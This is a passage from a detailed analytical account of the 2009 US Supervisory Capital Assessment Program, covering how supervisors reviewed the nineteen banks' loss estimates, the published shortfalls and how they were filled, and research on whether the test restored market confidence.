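SCAP was well suited to this kind of comparison. Hirtle and colleagues point out that nineteen banks were enough to form useful peer groups, such as regional banks, large traders and companies with big credit card businesses. Many of the banks had lent in the same places, against the same types of property and in the same years. If one such bank expected half the losses of another, the local housing market alone could not explain the difference, so the bank had to show that its borrowers were different.

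Hirtle and colleagues also think that having their own estimates gave supervisors leverage in these conversations. Supervisors could start from the gap between the two totals and ask the bank to explain it. Without their own estimates, they could only have asked whether each of the bank's assumptions sounded reasonable, and a skilled bank manager can defend a long series of reasonable assumptions that all push the total in the same direction.

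The same data could also reveal risks that no single bank's submission would show. A large exposure to one kind of property might be tolerable at one bank but alarming if ten banks shared it. These arguments come partly from insiders, since Stiroh was a leader in designing SCAP, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2020). But they do not depend on SCAP having ended the panic.

Comparing the banks could identify one that differed from its peers, but not a mistake that all of them made. If all nineteen had underestimated their mortgage losses by a third, none would have stood out. The agencies' industry-wide estimates offered some protection against this, since they did not start from the banks' forecasts. Comparison was also less useful for a company with no close peers, such as MetLife. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that adding some smaller companies might have given a few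 of the nineteen a larger peer group.

### The final figures

The Capital Assessment Group, also drawn from all three agencies, turned the teams' work into a capital requirement for each bank. GAO calls it the test's informal decision-making body. The group compared the estimates across banks and added them up to see whether the totals fitted the scenario. If each bank had persuaded its reviewers that its borrowers were safer than average, the total would have been too low for such a deep recession, even if each estimate looked defensible on its own.

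Supervisors projected each bank's capital in the more adverse scenario in roughly this way:

capital at end of 2010 = capital at end of 2008 + revenue − losses − additions to reserves − preferred dividends

They also accounted for taxes and for rules that limit how much expected tax relief a bank can count as capital. The table applies the formula, without taxes, to an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

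| | Bank's estimate | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 common capital, end of 2008 | 26 | 26 |
| Revenue over two years | +30 | +28 |
| Losses over two years | −32 | −35 |
| Additions to reserves | −2 | −3 |
| Preferred dividends | −1 | −1 |
| Tier 1 common capital, end of 2010 | 21 | 15 |
| Share of risk-weighted assets | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The bank passes on its own figures, since it needs 4 percent, or $20 billion. After the review it is $5 billion short. The supervisors raised its loss estimate by about 9 percent and cut its revenue estimate by about 7 percent. These modest changes to uncertain forecasts have a large effect because the bank's capital is small compared with its revenue and losses.

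Federal Reserve officials told GAO that most of the nineteen banks, using the same economic assumptions, had at first concluded that they needed no additional capital. The joint review found that ten of the nineteen did. The officials had reason to think well of their own review, and the agencies published only the supervisors' estimates, so outsiders cannot see which banks' results changed from no shortfall to a shortfall, or by how much.

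The gap does not prove that the banks were wrong, either. Some told GAO that the supervisors' loss rates suited a worse recession than the one in the scenario, though they accepted the need for caution. The banks may have been too hopeful and the supervisors too severe. But the gap does show that a common scenario and a common form were not enough to settle how much the banks would lose. If the agencies had only collected the forms and published the banks' answers, most banks would have passed.

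The Treasury's promise to cover any capital shortfall also made it easier for the supervisors to be strict, because they had less reason to fear that bad results would destroy a bank. Tim Clark, a Federal Reserve official and one of the chief architects of its stress tests, recalled in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2019) that his colleagues insisted on a real test and did not know how it would turn out. Because of the promise, they knew that the worst outcome was another large injection of public money into the banks. Without it, Clark said, it would have been much harder to report whatever they found.

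### How the agencies settled disputes

The Federal Reserve led the discussions and set up a voting system for contentious questions, but the agencies generally reached agreement without it. Officials from the OCC and the FDIC told GAO that they felt adequately involved when the agencies tailored the loss estimates to each bank. Staff from all three agencies helped draft the two papers that the Federal Reserve published.

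They argued, most notably about the accounting guidance of 9 April, which was issued when the review was well under way. Suppose a bank values a mortgage security at $100 on its books, the market price is $60, and the bank expects to lose only $10 to homeowner defaults. Previously, a bank that judged the security impaired had to write it down to $60. The new guidance let a bank that did not expect to sell subtract only the $10 from its profits.

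Staff who wanted to follow the new guidance argued that much of the price drop came from a shortage of buyers, so the smaller figure was in some ways closer to what the bank would lose. Their opponents replied that a bank forced to sell in a deep recession would lose the full $40.

The eventual decision was to accept the guidance in the baseline but not in the more adverse scenario. The agencies set capital requirements against the more adverse scenario only, so the side that wanted stricter treatment prevailed where it affected how much capital a bank had to raise.

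It also won a dispute about whether to count the assets that the accounting change of January 2010 would bring back onto balance sheets. FDIC officials remembered the arguments as productive because people from different agencies and professions brought different views. But officials who took part in a successful project may play down its quarrels, and GAO noted that not everyone was satisfied with the coordination.

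### What the banks complained about

Most banks spoke well of the review. Many of their officials were impressed by the on-site teams, and most said they got prompt answers to their questions. Some banks in the middle of a merger said the test sped up combining their financial systems, because staff from both sides had to produce joint figures quickly.

The banks' main complaint remained that the Federal Reserve did not fully explain its loss estimates, and one of the regulators agreed it could have shared more detail. Some bank officials said this made the review less efficient, because they could not tell which information the examiners needed. A bank that believed its loans were unusually safe might not know whether the supervisors' model already accounted for the reason. But the agencies had some reason to withhold details, since a bank that knows exactly how the model works can shape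 its answers to suit it.

### Cooperation after the test

The agencies worked together less closely once the emergency had passed. Later in 2009, the Federal Reserve consulted the Treasury and cut the requirement for GMAC, the car lender, from $5.6 billion to $3.8 billion, mainly because the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler had cost GMAC less than expected. The OCC and the FDIC had done much of the work on the original requirement but took no part in the decision to reduce it, even though the FDIC was the main federal supervisor of GMAC's retail bank.

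When GAO reported in September 2010, the three agencies had still not met to review what had and had not worked in SCAP. The Federal Reserve had held a review meeting, but only for its own staff, so the OCC and the FDIC had no chance to say which parts of the process they would keep or change.

Both agencies also told GAO that cooperation was weaker in the next horizontal reviews, particularly at the design stage. These reviews covered capital planning at 28 large bank holding companies and pay practices at 25. The FDIC said the Federal Reserve had left it out of meetings to combine the findings on pay. The Federal Reserve answered that it had involved the FDIC wherever a company owned a bank the FDIC supervised, though most did not. During SCAP, by contrast, staff from all three agencies had studied all nineteen companies, including those their own agency did not oversee.

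## April to December 2009: publishing the results and filling the shortfalls

Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank secret. The agencies decided to publish the results of this test under each bank's name.

The Federal Reserve said it was breaking with normal practice because the test would reduce uncertainty more effectively if people could see its methods and results. If the agencies had announced only that ten of the nineteen banks needed capital, investors would still have had to guess which ten.

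Publication was also risky. If supervisors announce that a bank would run short of capital in a deep recession, large depositors and lenders without insurance have a reason to take their money out before others do, and the bank could fail even if the recession never comes. GAO reported that opponents of disclosure feared such runs, especially on weaker banks, if the government had no capital ready. Supporters thought openness would help the public understand the banks' risks and would improve bank supervision.

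The Treasury's promise of capital answered much of this objection. Officials also said before the results came out that they would not let any of the nineteen banks fail, according to a press report that the finance blog Naked Capitalism (2009) quoted in April. A lender who read that a bank was short of capital could therefore expect it to get more.

On 24 April the agencies published the scenarios and the method, so analysts could argue about the test before they knew which banks had done badly. On 6 May the agencies explained the capital targets and previewed what they would disclose. On 7 May they published the results by bank and by kind of loan. By then newspapers had reported that ten banks would need capital, and how much some of them would need. The agencies never published the results for the baseline scenario.

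### The results of 7 May

In the more adverse scenario, supervisors estimated that the nineteen banks would lose $599.2 billion over 2009 and 2010. The last column below shows the loss rates the agencies had given the banks as guidance.

| Source of loss | Billions of dollars | Percent of loans | Guidance (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 102.3 | 8.8 | 7–8.5 |
| Second mortgages and home credit lines | 83.2 | 13.8 | 12–16 |
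| Business loans | 60.1 | 6.1 | 5–8 |
| Commercial property | 53.0 | 8.5 | 9–12 |
| Credit cards | 82.4 | 22.5 | 18–20 |
| Securities | 35.2 | | |
| Trading positions and trading partners | 99.3 | | |
| Other | 83.7 | | |
| Total | 599.2 | | |

The final rate for credit cards was above the guidance and the rate for commercial property was below it, so the supervisors had not simply applied their own ranges.

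Under the test's assumptions, the banks would lose 9.1 percent of the value of their loans over two years. The worst two-year rate in the series that GAO reproduced, which starts in 1921, was 8.75 percent, in 1933. Dugan added in an OCC statement (2009) that the test assumed very high losses on every kind of loan at once, although losses on different kinds had usually peaked at different times. Bernanke told the Federal Reserve conference in May that two recent outside estimates fell on either side of the supervisors' figure. The estimate from the International Monetary Fund implied a loss rate of about 8 percent, and one from a rating agency came to about 4.75 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over two years.

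A bank could have large losses and still have no shortfall. American Express had the highest loan loss rate of the nineteen, 14.3 percent, but its $11.9 billion of revenue and reserves more than covered its $11.2 billion of losses. It was one of nine banks that needed no more capital. The other ten would have needed $185 billion at the end of 2008. The agencies reduced this to $74.6 billion to account for steps the banks had taken since then and for good results in early 2009.

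### The calculation for Bank of America

Bank of America had the largest remaining shortfall, and readers can follow most of the calculation from the published figures. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 1 common |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, end of 2008 | 173.2 | 74.5 |
| Revenue, less additions to reserves | +74.5 | +74.5 |
| Losses | −136.6 | −136.6 |
| Losses already recorded on loans from mergers | +13.3 | +13.3 |
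| Capital, end of 2010, before tax and dividends | 124.4 | 25.7 |
| Target (6 and 4 percent of 1,633.8) | 98.0 | 65.4 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +26.4 | −39.7 |

The bank passes the tier 1 test easily but fails the common equity test by a wide margin. The official shortfall at the end of 2008 was $46.5 billion, $6.8 billion more than in the table, because supervisors took several further steps.

One was tax, since a bank that loses money can often use the loss to reduce its later tax bills. At the 35 percent rate the supervisors assumed, the net loss of $48.8 billion in the table would bring $17.1 billion in tax relief. Counting all of that as capital would cut the shortfall to $22.6 billion, but the capital rules limit how much a bank may count because the relief is worth nothing to a bank that never returns to profit.

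Two other steps increased the shortfall. Supervisors subtracted the dividends the bank would owe on its preferred shares and added the assets that would return to its balance sheet in 2010. Every $100 billion of extra risk-weighted assets raises the common equity target by $4 billion. The Federal Reserve did not publish the amounts for these steps for each bank, so an outsider who understands the $46.5 billion figure still cannot reproduce it.

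Supervisors then subtracted $10.9 billion for completed or contracted transactions and first-quarter results. They subtracted another $1.8 billion because a government guarantee on some of the bank's assets lowered its risk-weighted assets. That left $33.9 billion, allowing for rounding.

### Why the shortfall was in common equity

Of Bank of America's $173.2 billion of tier 1 capital, $98.7 billion was not common equity. The same rough calculation for all nineteen banks together, before tax and dividends, gives a similar result, with a tier 1 ratio of 8.5 percent and a tier 1 common ratio of 3.1 percent at the end of 2010. Only GMAC and Regions, a regional bank, needed more total tier 1 capital as well as more common equity.

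The outcome therefore depended heavily on the 4 percent common equity target. Bernanke explained that 6 percent was the existing tier 1 threshold for calling a bank "well capitalized". The agencies added the common equity target partly because investors were watching common shares closely. Bernanke acknowledged that no single measure of capital was universally accepted.

Many analysts had expected the agencies to use tangible common equity, which leaves out intangible assets such as goodwill (what a bank paid for another company beyond the value of that company's net assets). Gerard Cassidy of RBC Capital Markets calculated that the combined shortfall would have been more than $68 billion larger on that measure, partly because it includes losses on securities a bank has not yet sold.

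A bank can fill a gap in common equity without raising new money. If investors swap $10 billion of preferred shares for common shares, tier 1 capital stays the same but common equity rises by $10 billion. Those investors now take losses sooner, but the total available to absorb losses has not changed.

Citigroup relied mainly on exchanging preferred shares for common shares. Its shortfall at the end of 2008 was $92.6 billion, half the total for all ten banks. The exchange, announced on 27 February, reduced this by $58.1 billion, and other transactions and first-quarter results reduced it by another $29 billion, leaving $5.5 billion. The exchange included some of the Treasury's preferred shares and would leave the Treasury with 36 percent of the company. It required no new public money, but it moved taxpayers further back in the line for repayment.

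Citigroup accounted for $87.1 billion of the $110.4 billion difference between the first total and the final one. Someone who regarded the exchange as mere relabeling would have put the banks' remaining shortfall at more than $130 billion.

### Did the banks bargain down the results?

Two days after the results came out, *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the Federal Reserve had cut several shortfalls after two weeks of intense bargaining. At least half the banks had objected to their preliminary figures. Some said supervisors had underestimated their revenue or their ability to cut costs, and others wanted more credit for pending transactions. Officials worried that Wells Fargo, whose chairman had publicly called the tests "asinine", might sue.

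The table compares the preliminary figures in the press with those the Federal Reserve published, in billions of dollars.

| | Preliminary, according to the press | Published, for end of 2008 | Published, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | over 50 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | about 35 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | none | 2.3 | 0.6 |

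Federal Reserve officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that some newspapers had printed figures from before the adjustments for transactions and first-quarter results, and that commentators had mistaken these adjustments for concessions. The panel included this explanation in its June report, *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009).

The published figures support this explanation for three of the banks. At Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, the reported preliminary figure matches the official one for the end of 2008. At Citigroup, subtracting the share exchange from $92.6 billion leaves $34.5 billion, close to the $35 billion reported in the press. For these banks, supervisors seem to have kept their estimates of losses and revenue unchanged and given credit for later events.

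Which events to count was still open to argument. Citigroup's executives persuaded the Federal Reserve to count pending deals. This was reasonable if the deals were firm, but the bank would get the capital only if they went through.

Bank of America's reported figure was at least $3.5 billion higher than its published figure for the end of 2008, so the adjustments cannot explain the whole fall. A spokesman for the bank attributed the drop to first-quarter results and to mistakes by the regulators, and said "It wasn't lobbying." SunTrust also reportedly got its figure reduced by finding mathematical errors. PNC's executives, by contrast, believed on 6 May that the bank needed no capital, and learned the next morning that it was $600 million short.

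Adjusting for first-quarter results also reopened the argument about the accounting guidance of 9 April. The agencies had refused to apply it to losses in the more adverse scenario, but seven of the nineteen banks had used it in their first-quarter accounts, which could raise their profits and so reduce any shortfall. The Panel estimated the effect at no more than about $5.6 billion, most of it at Wells Fargo. It could not calculate the actual effect because the Federal Reserve had combined first-quarter results and transactions into one figure for most banks.

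Critics thought the banks had too much influence. Yves (2009), in *Details on Banks' Victory Over Treasury in Stress Tests Emerge*, complained that the banks had acted as at least equal partners in what should have been a regulatory examination. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that regulators had let the banks bargain over the results. But Enrich and colleagues pointed out that examiners routinely show a bank their preliminary findings and correct any that the bank proves wrong. With only ten weeks to examine nineteen companies, the supervisors were bound to make some mistakes.

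Letting banks correct the mistakes can still bias the results, because a bank has much more reason to report an error that overstates its shortfall than one that understates it. If supervisors make both kinds of error equally often and banks report only the overstatements, the total shortfall will end up too low. Supervisors therefore have to look for understatements themselves. PNC's late increase, and similar increases that regulators said they had made at other banks, suggest that supervisors did some of this checking.

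The Panel had asked two Berkeley professors, Eric Talley and Johan Walden, to review the test. They warned that so much contact with the banks could undermine the test's objectivity. When they asked the Federal Reserve to show them how it had tailored the estimates for one or two unnamed banks, its researchers replied that this was not feasible. The professors believed the staff were competent and acting in good faith, but could neither confirm nor reject the claim that the results were objective.

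GAO was later able to examine each bank's initial results, the changes to them and the Federal Reserve's reasons for the changes, and it concluded that the process had been mostly successful. Outsiders in May 2009 did not have this access and had to trust the supervisors. The published results were the supervisors' own estimates, revised after the banks had a chance to object, so they were not independent in the way that an audit by someone with no dealings with the banks would be.

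### Was the test too mild?

Other critics objected to the scenarios. Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the crisis, said that the economy in 2009 was already worse than the more adverse scenario. The agencies had designed that scenario in February as an unlikely recession, but in April the International Monetary Fund forecast almost the same unemployment rates, 8.9 percent in 2009 and 10.1 percent in 2010.

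Roubini was right about unemployment, which was above the scenario's path in every quarter of 2009. But house prices had fallen by only about 2 percent by the end of the year, compared with 21 percent in the scenario. The loss rates suited a deeper recession than the scenario's, as some banks had complained. Supervisors expected loan losses worse than those of the 1930s with unemployment at about 10 percent, compared with 25 percent in the Depression.

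Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, objected that the test stopped at the end of 2010. A bank could pass even if many of its loans, such as those on commercial property, were likely to go bad in 2012. A Deutsche Bank study of property loans packaged into securities estimated that 44 percent of those due in 2009, by value, would not qualify for refinancing, compared with 78 percent of those due in 2012. Supervisors also required reserves for 2011, but these covered only one more year. Responding to the general concern about later losses, Bernanke said they would matter only if they were much larger than the banks' earnings in those years, which he did not expect.

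The Congressional Oversight Panel adopted its report unanimously and published it on 9 June. Talley and Walden had found the Federal Reserve's approach reasonable and conservative, and the Panel commended the Federal Reserve for releasing an unprecedented amount of information. But the Panel also wrote that outsiders could not repeat the calculations, which made the results less reliable and harder for the public to trust.

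The Panel was also concerned that the supervisors had relied on the banks' records without checking whether a bank owned all the mortgages it listed. Its other concern was that the banks' projected earnings depended on federal guarantees and emergency loans, which let them borrow cheaply. A bank might earn much less without that support, and the published results did not show how much less.

The Panel wanted the Federal Reserve to publish the baseline results and enough of the method for analysts to try other assumptions. It also called for a new test if unemployment in 2009 averaged more than the scenario's 8.9 percent, and for further tests as long as banks held large amounts of troubled assets. It repeated in its *August Oversight Report* (2009) that the agencies should run the test again if conditions became worse than in the scenario.

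### Filling the gap

The ten banks had until 8 June to submit a plan for raising the capital and until 9 November to carry it out. They could sell new shares or businesses, or convert preferred shares into common ones. They could not just wait for profits, because supervisors had already counted their expected revenue. The Panel worried that buyers would offer low prices to a bank that had to sell by a known date.

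A bank that could not raise enough capital could apply to the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program. Under the terms Ross and colleagues describe, the Treasury would buy preferred shares paying a 9 percent annual dividend, and the bank could convert them into common shares with its regulator's approval. Any preferred shares that remained after seven years would convert automatically. The conversion price was 10 percent below the bank's share price on 9 February 2009, the day before the Treasury announced its plan.

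Because that price was fixed, the program worked like insurance. Suppose a bank's shares stood at $10 on 9 February, making the conversion price $9. If the bank took $9 billion from the Treasury, it could later convert this into one billion common shares. If the market price had fallen to $4 by then, the bank would still have received $9 per share, and the Treasury would hold shares worth $4 billion.

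The other terms encouraged banks to look for private investors first. The 9 percent dividend was expensive, and participants had to accept limits on executive pay, dividends, share purchases and cash acquisitions. They also had to send the Treasury monthly lending reports, which would be published online. A bank could apply as soon as the results came out and put off taking the money for six months while it sought private capital.

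Some banks raised money almost at once. On 8 May Wells Fargo sold $7.5 billion of shares, more than the $6 billion it had planned, and Morgan Stanley sold $4 billion. By the end of September every bank except GMAC had met its requirement. The table shows the position at the November deadline, in billions of dollars.

| | Needed | Raised | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 | 35.9 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
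| Wells Fargo | 13.7 | 13.7 | New shares |
| GMAC | 11.5 | 4.6 | New shares |
| Citigroup | 5.5 | 5.6 | Conversion |
| Regions | 2.5 | 2.5 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
| SunTrust | 2.2 | 2.2 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 | 2.3 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 | 7.0 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 | 1.7 | New shares, asset sales, conversion |
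| PNC | 0.6 | 1.1 | New shares, asset sales |
| Total | 74.6 | 76.6 | |

Seven of the ten banks converted some preferred shares, so not all of the $76.6 billion was new money. The nine banks that met their targets also still benefited from earlier government help. The preferred shares the Treasury already held were a large part of why almost none of them was short of total tier 1 capital.

The Treasury received no applications for the Capital Assistance Program and closed it on 9 November. Its Office of Financial Stability took the lack of applications as a sign that the stress test and the government's other measures had worked. Ross and colleagues raise the possibility that banks stayed away because of the cost or the stigma. Both explanations could be true, because a bank can turn down expensive government capital only if private investors are willing to buy its shares. The program may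 also have helped without being used, by making investors more willing to buy shares in banks that the Treasury had offered to support.

Of the ten banks with shortfalls, only GMAC could not raise enough private capital by the deadline, even though the Federal Reserve later lowered its requirement. Its shortfall had grown from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion during the test, while adjustments reduced those of the other nine. Supervisors had allowed for the possible bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler, whose customers and dealers GMAC financed, and they expected that after adding to its reserves it would have no net revenue to offset its losses. On 30 December the Treasury gave GMAC $3.8 billion from the TARP program for the car industry. The Treasury had promised public money to any bank that could not find private investors, but the program created for that purpose had closed seven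 weeks earlier.

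## Why confidence returned: the research since 2009

Insuring the debt of large US banks against default cost less than a third as much in December 2009 as it had in March. There are four main explanations for the recovery. The test may have told investors which banks were weak, and how weak. The banks may have become safer because they held more common equity. Investors may have concluded that the government would not let any of the nineteen tested banks fail. Or markets may have been recovering for other reasons, and the test happened to come at the same time.

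All four could be partly true, but they have different implications for anyone copying the test. Comparable figures could help in other fields too if investors mainly needed information. But if they mainly needed a guarantee, publishing the same figures without one might do little good, or even some harm.

### Prices turned before the results came out

The table gives prices on the first trading day of each month in 2009, from the series GAO assembled. It gives share prices as percentages of their level in early autumn 2007.

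| | Feb | March | April | May | June | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of eighteen tested banks | 32 | 25 | 32 | 39 | 45 | 53 |
| All financial shares | 28 | 21 | 28 | 32 | 38 | 44 |
| S&P 500 | 53 | 45 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 67 |
| Yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt, twelve tested banks | $3.28 | $6.14 | $5.89 | $4.21 | $2.45 | $1.94 |

Bank shares were lowest in March. By the start of May, a week before the agencies published the results, they had risen by 54 percent, which was about 70 percent of their gain between March and June. About half of the fall in the cost of default insurance had also occurred by then.

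Other shares were rising too. Between March and May, the S&P 500 gained 25 percent and financial shares as a whole gained 51 percent, almost as much as the tested banks. During May, when the results were published, the tested banks gained 15 percent and financial shares 16 percent. The tested banks were a large part of the financial sector, so their shares and the sector's would have moved together to some extent whatever the cause.

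The results of 7 May could have raised prices in April only if investors anticipated them, which they could partly do from the methods published on 24 April and from early press reports. Investors who expected mild results would have bought shares early, and that part of the April gain would be due to the test. But in the same weeks the banks reported their first-quarter profits and the new accounting guidance came out, and either could have raised prices without the test.

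Price changes on the day of the announcement are also hard to interpret, because they measure only how far the results differed from what investors expected. If investors think a bank is $10 billion short and the agencies announce $5 billion, its shares should rise, even though the bank failed the test. If investors guessed the shortfall correctly, the price should not move.

Monthly prices therefore cannot distinguish between the four explanations, but they rule out the possibility that the panic lasted until the agencies published and then stopped.

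### What investors already knew

Daily share prices allow a more precise test. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied the eighteen tested banks with listed shares. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would normally have had.

They estimated the normal return by measuring how closely each bank's shares had followed an index of financial shares between July 2006 and June 2007, before the crisis. If a bank's shares usually moved one-for-one with the index but rose 5 percent on a day when the index rose 2 percent, its abnormal return was 3 percentage points. They added up these returns over three trading days around each of four events. They compared the results for the nine listed banks that turned out to have a shortfall, the nine that did not, and the fifty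 next-largest listed banks, which were not tested.

The table shows average abnormal returns in percent. The first figure in each cell weights every bank equally, and the second gives more weight to banks with a higher market value.

| Event | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without one | Next fifty banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 9–11 February | −1.2 / 1.2 | −1.3 / −0.4 | −4.3 / −1.1 |
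| Reassurances and capital terms, 23–25 February | 24.6 / 16.8 | 1.9 / −0.1 | −0.2 / −1.0 |
| Publication of the methods, 23–27 April | −3.9 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 0.5 | −5.4 / −3.0 |
| Publication of the results, 6–8 May | 12.8 / 10.1 | 3.1 / −2.2 | 2.5 / −0.3 |

Investors seem to have worked out for themselves which banks were short of capital. Those banks' shares began to lag the others around 10 January, a month before the Treasury announced the test. In late February, when officials gave reassurances that mattered mainly to weak banks, the shares that jumped were those of banks the agencies would find short of capital ten weeks later. When the agencies confirmed in May that nine listed banks had enough capital, those banks' shares did not clearly react.

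Shares of the banks with shortfalls rose at least 10 percent in May, even though those banks had just failed the tests. One likely reason is that the combined shortfall was $75 billion, below the consensus forecast of $100 billion to $200 billion.

To check this, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's abnormal return in late February to estimate how large a shortfall investors had expected, reasoning that the reassurances would help a bank more if investors expected it to be short. The February returns predicted the size of the shortfalls fairly well. Among banks with the same February return, a shortfall larger by 1 percent of assets went with a May return about 11 percentage points lower. (The paper does not give the unit for shortfalls, but its averages fit only if the unit is dollars per $1,000 of assets.) The shortfalls alone explained almost none of the differences between banks'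 May returns, but the shortfalls and February returns together explained about 62 percent.

The researchers concluded that investors had known which banks were short of capital but not by how much. Their journal version, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, reached the same conclusion. To allow for leaks, they also tried a window that began twelve trading days before the results, and the findings were similar.

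The evidence is still thin, because it comes from eighteen banks and depends on an indirect measure of what investors expected. The method also assumes that a bank's shares followed the financial index in 2009 as they had before the crisis. Shares in a bank close to insolvency tend to swing more than before, so on days when financial shares rose, the method would have counted some ordinary movement as abnormal. The February returns would then partly reflect how volatile each share had become, rather than what investors expected.

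If the conclusion is right, investors could apparently tell the sound banks from the weak by early 2009, at least roughly, but they lacked a reliable estimate of how much the weak banks would lose. This differs from the usual account, in which investors could not tell the two groups apart.

One of the three researchers took up the wider debate in a blog post, Morgan (2011), *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*. His earlier work had found that rating agencies disagree more about banks than about any other kind of firm except insurers, which suggests that outsiders find banks hard to judge. Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrarajah Nimalendran had found that bank profits were smoother and easier to predict than those of comparable firms, and called banks "boring". But in a later study they found that trading patterns in bank shares pointed to much greater uncertainty during the crisis,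 and they too concluded that the test had given investors new information.

Morgan wrote that if one grants that the panic was about a lack of information, the test ended it by supplying information. The event study does not test that premise. It shows that investors learned something in May, but it cannot show how they would have behaved had they learned nothing.

### Studies of later tests

Researchers have since applied similar methods to the annual US tests. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, by Ahnert et al., cites three studies which found that publishing the results significantly affected share prices or the cost of default insurance: Morgan and colleagues' study of the 2009 tests; Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017); and Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro (2020). A fourth study, by Neretina, Sahin and De Haan (2014), found no significant market effect.

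The studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. Good news about one bank and bad news about another can cancel out in an average, even if investors have learned a lot about both.

In later tests the results also affected how much a bank could pay its shareholders, so its share price might rise only because investors expected a bigger dividend. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, separated news about payouts from news about resilience by comparing how different assets reacted. They found that investors valued the results as a sign of a bank's resilience, not only as news about payouts. This supports the idea that supervisors can tell investors something useful about banks, though the evidence comes from much calmer conditions than those of 2009.

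### The promise behind the banks

Peristiani and colleagues found the largest share price reaction in late February, before the stress tests had produced any results. On 23 February the government said it presumed that banks would stay in private hands. The next day, Bernanke told a Senate committee that he saw no reason to nationalize a bank "when it just isn't necessary". When a senator suggested to him that some banks were too big to fail, he answered "Absolutely." On 25 February the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital.

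The researchers used the cost of default insurance to find out which of these announcements mattered. They argued that the capital terms mainly concerned shareholders, because they determined how much of a bank the Treasury might end up owning, while a government takeover could hurt bondholders as well. Over the three days, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt fell by 29 to 45 cents more at the banks with shortfalls than at the others, depending on the index used. They took this as a sign that investors had become less worried about nationalization.

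The inference is not conclusive, because bondholders also gain if a bank can get Treasury capital, which takes losses before they do. But both readings credit a promise of government support, and neither depends on what supervisors would later find in the banks' loan files.

However, the reassurances did not end the panic by themselves. Less than a week later, on the first trading day of March, bank shares were at the lowest point in GAO's series, and default insurance cost nearly twice as much as it had a month before. The event study measures returns against an index of financial shares, so it shows that the weak banks did better than the rest of a falling sector.

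About a week after the reassurances, shares in the next fifty banks, which were smaller and not tested, started to fall relative to the financial index, while shares in the tested banks held roughly steady. Peristiani and colleagues suggest investors had realized that the government had made no explicit commitment to support the smaller banks. They also note that those banks' commercial property loans were getting worse, which could have caused the same pattern without any difference in government support.

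The rating agencies were more explicit about the government's role. In 2009 Moody's raised its ratings for deposits and senior debt at the six largest US banks because it expected "a very high probability of systemic support". Standard & Poor's said that Citigroup's rating would have been four notches lower without government help. It also lowered its stand-alone rating of Citigroup's Korean subsidiary because it was unsure whether the US government wanted Citigroup to support its foreign businesses. Ross and colleagues cite a government report that says the test's $100 billion threshold looked to some like an official way of listing the banks that were too big to fail.

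The test may have made the promise easier to believe. Before May, nobody outside the agencies knew whether supporting these banks would cost tens of billions of dollars or many hundreds of billions. An official estimate of $75 billion, if investors trusted it, suggested that the government could afford to keep the promise. The information and the guarantee would then have strengthened each other, and no study of share prices could cleanly separate their effects.

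### How much safer the banks became

The nineteen banks' tier 1 common capital rose by half in 2009, from $412.5 billion to $621.9 billion. As a share of risk-weighted assets, it went from 5.3 to 8.3 percent, and it increased at every bank except GMAC and MetLife.

Total tier 1 capital, which includes preferred shares, rose by only about 1 percent, from $836.7 billion to $846.2 billion. Banks had converted preferred shares into common shares, and several had sold common shares to buy back the Treasury's preferred shares. By the end of the year, this had greatly improved the quality of their capital. It was a major change for shareholders and the Treasury, but bondholders had less reason to feel safer because both kinds of capital protect them.

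The timing also makes it unlikely that new capital started the recovery. US banks and thrifts sold $62.9 billion of common shares in the second quarter, after almost none in the first, and according to GAO the surge came after the results were published. By then share prices had been rising for two months. Investors probably bought the new shares because they were already more confident, and their purchases then made the banks safer, which justified some of that confidence.

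The capital requirement may also have made share sales less of a warning to investors. Investors learn much less about a bank's condition when it sells shares because its supervisor has published an amount and a deadline, as happened to ten banks in May 2009, than when it chooses to sell. The event studies do not test this idea, but it would explain how banks raised so much so quickly after a quarter in which hardly any had tried.

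### Why publishing results can do damage

Feldberg and Metrick call transparency in bank supervision "a double-edged sword", and economists have worked out two ways in which it can cut.

Disclosure can stop banks from agreeing to share risks. Suppose each of several banks may run short of cash next year, and none knows which ones will. They can all gain by agreeing now that those with enough cash will lend to those without. If a supervisor announces which banks will run short before they agree, the others no longer have a reason to sign, and the banks that need the loans lose that protection. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

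Goldstein and Leitner (2018) model this problem in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In their model, disclosure is sometimes better than silence, because if the average bank looks bad enough, nobody will share risks with a bank they know nothing about. An earlier version of the paper concluded that a regulator should reveal nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times. For example, it could tell investors only whether each bank is above or below a cutoff. The 2009 test disclosed much more, with a separate loss estimate for each bank and each major kind of loan.

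The other danger is a run. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) studies how a government should weigh this danger against the benefits of openness, and how the answer depends on the government's finances. The example below is a simplified version of the paper's argument, with invented figures in billions of dollars.

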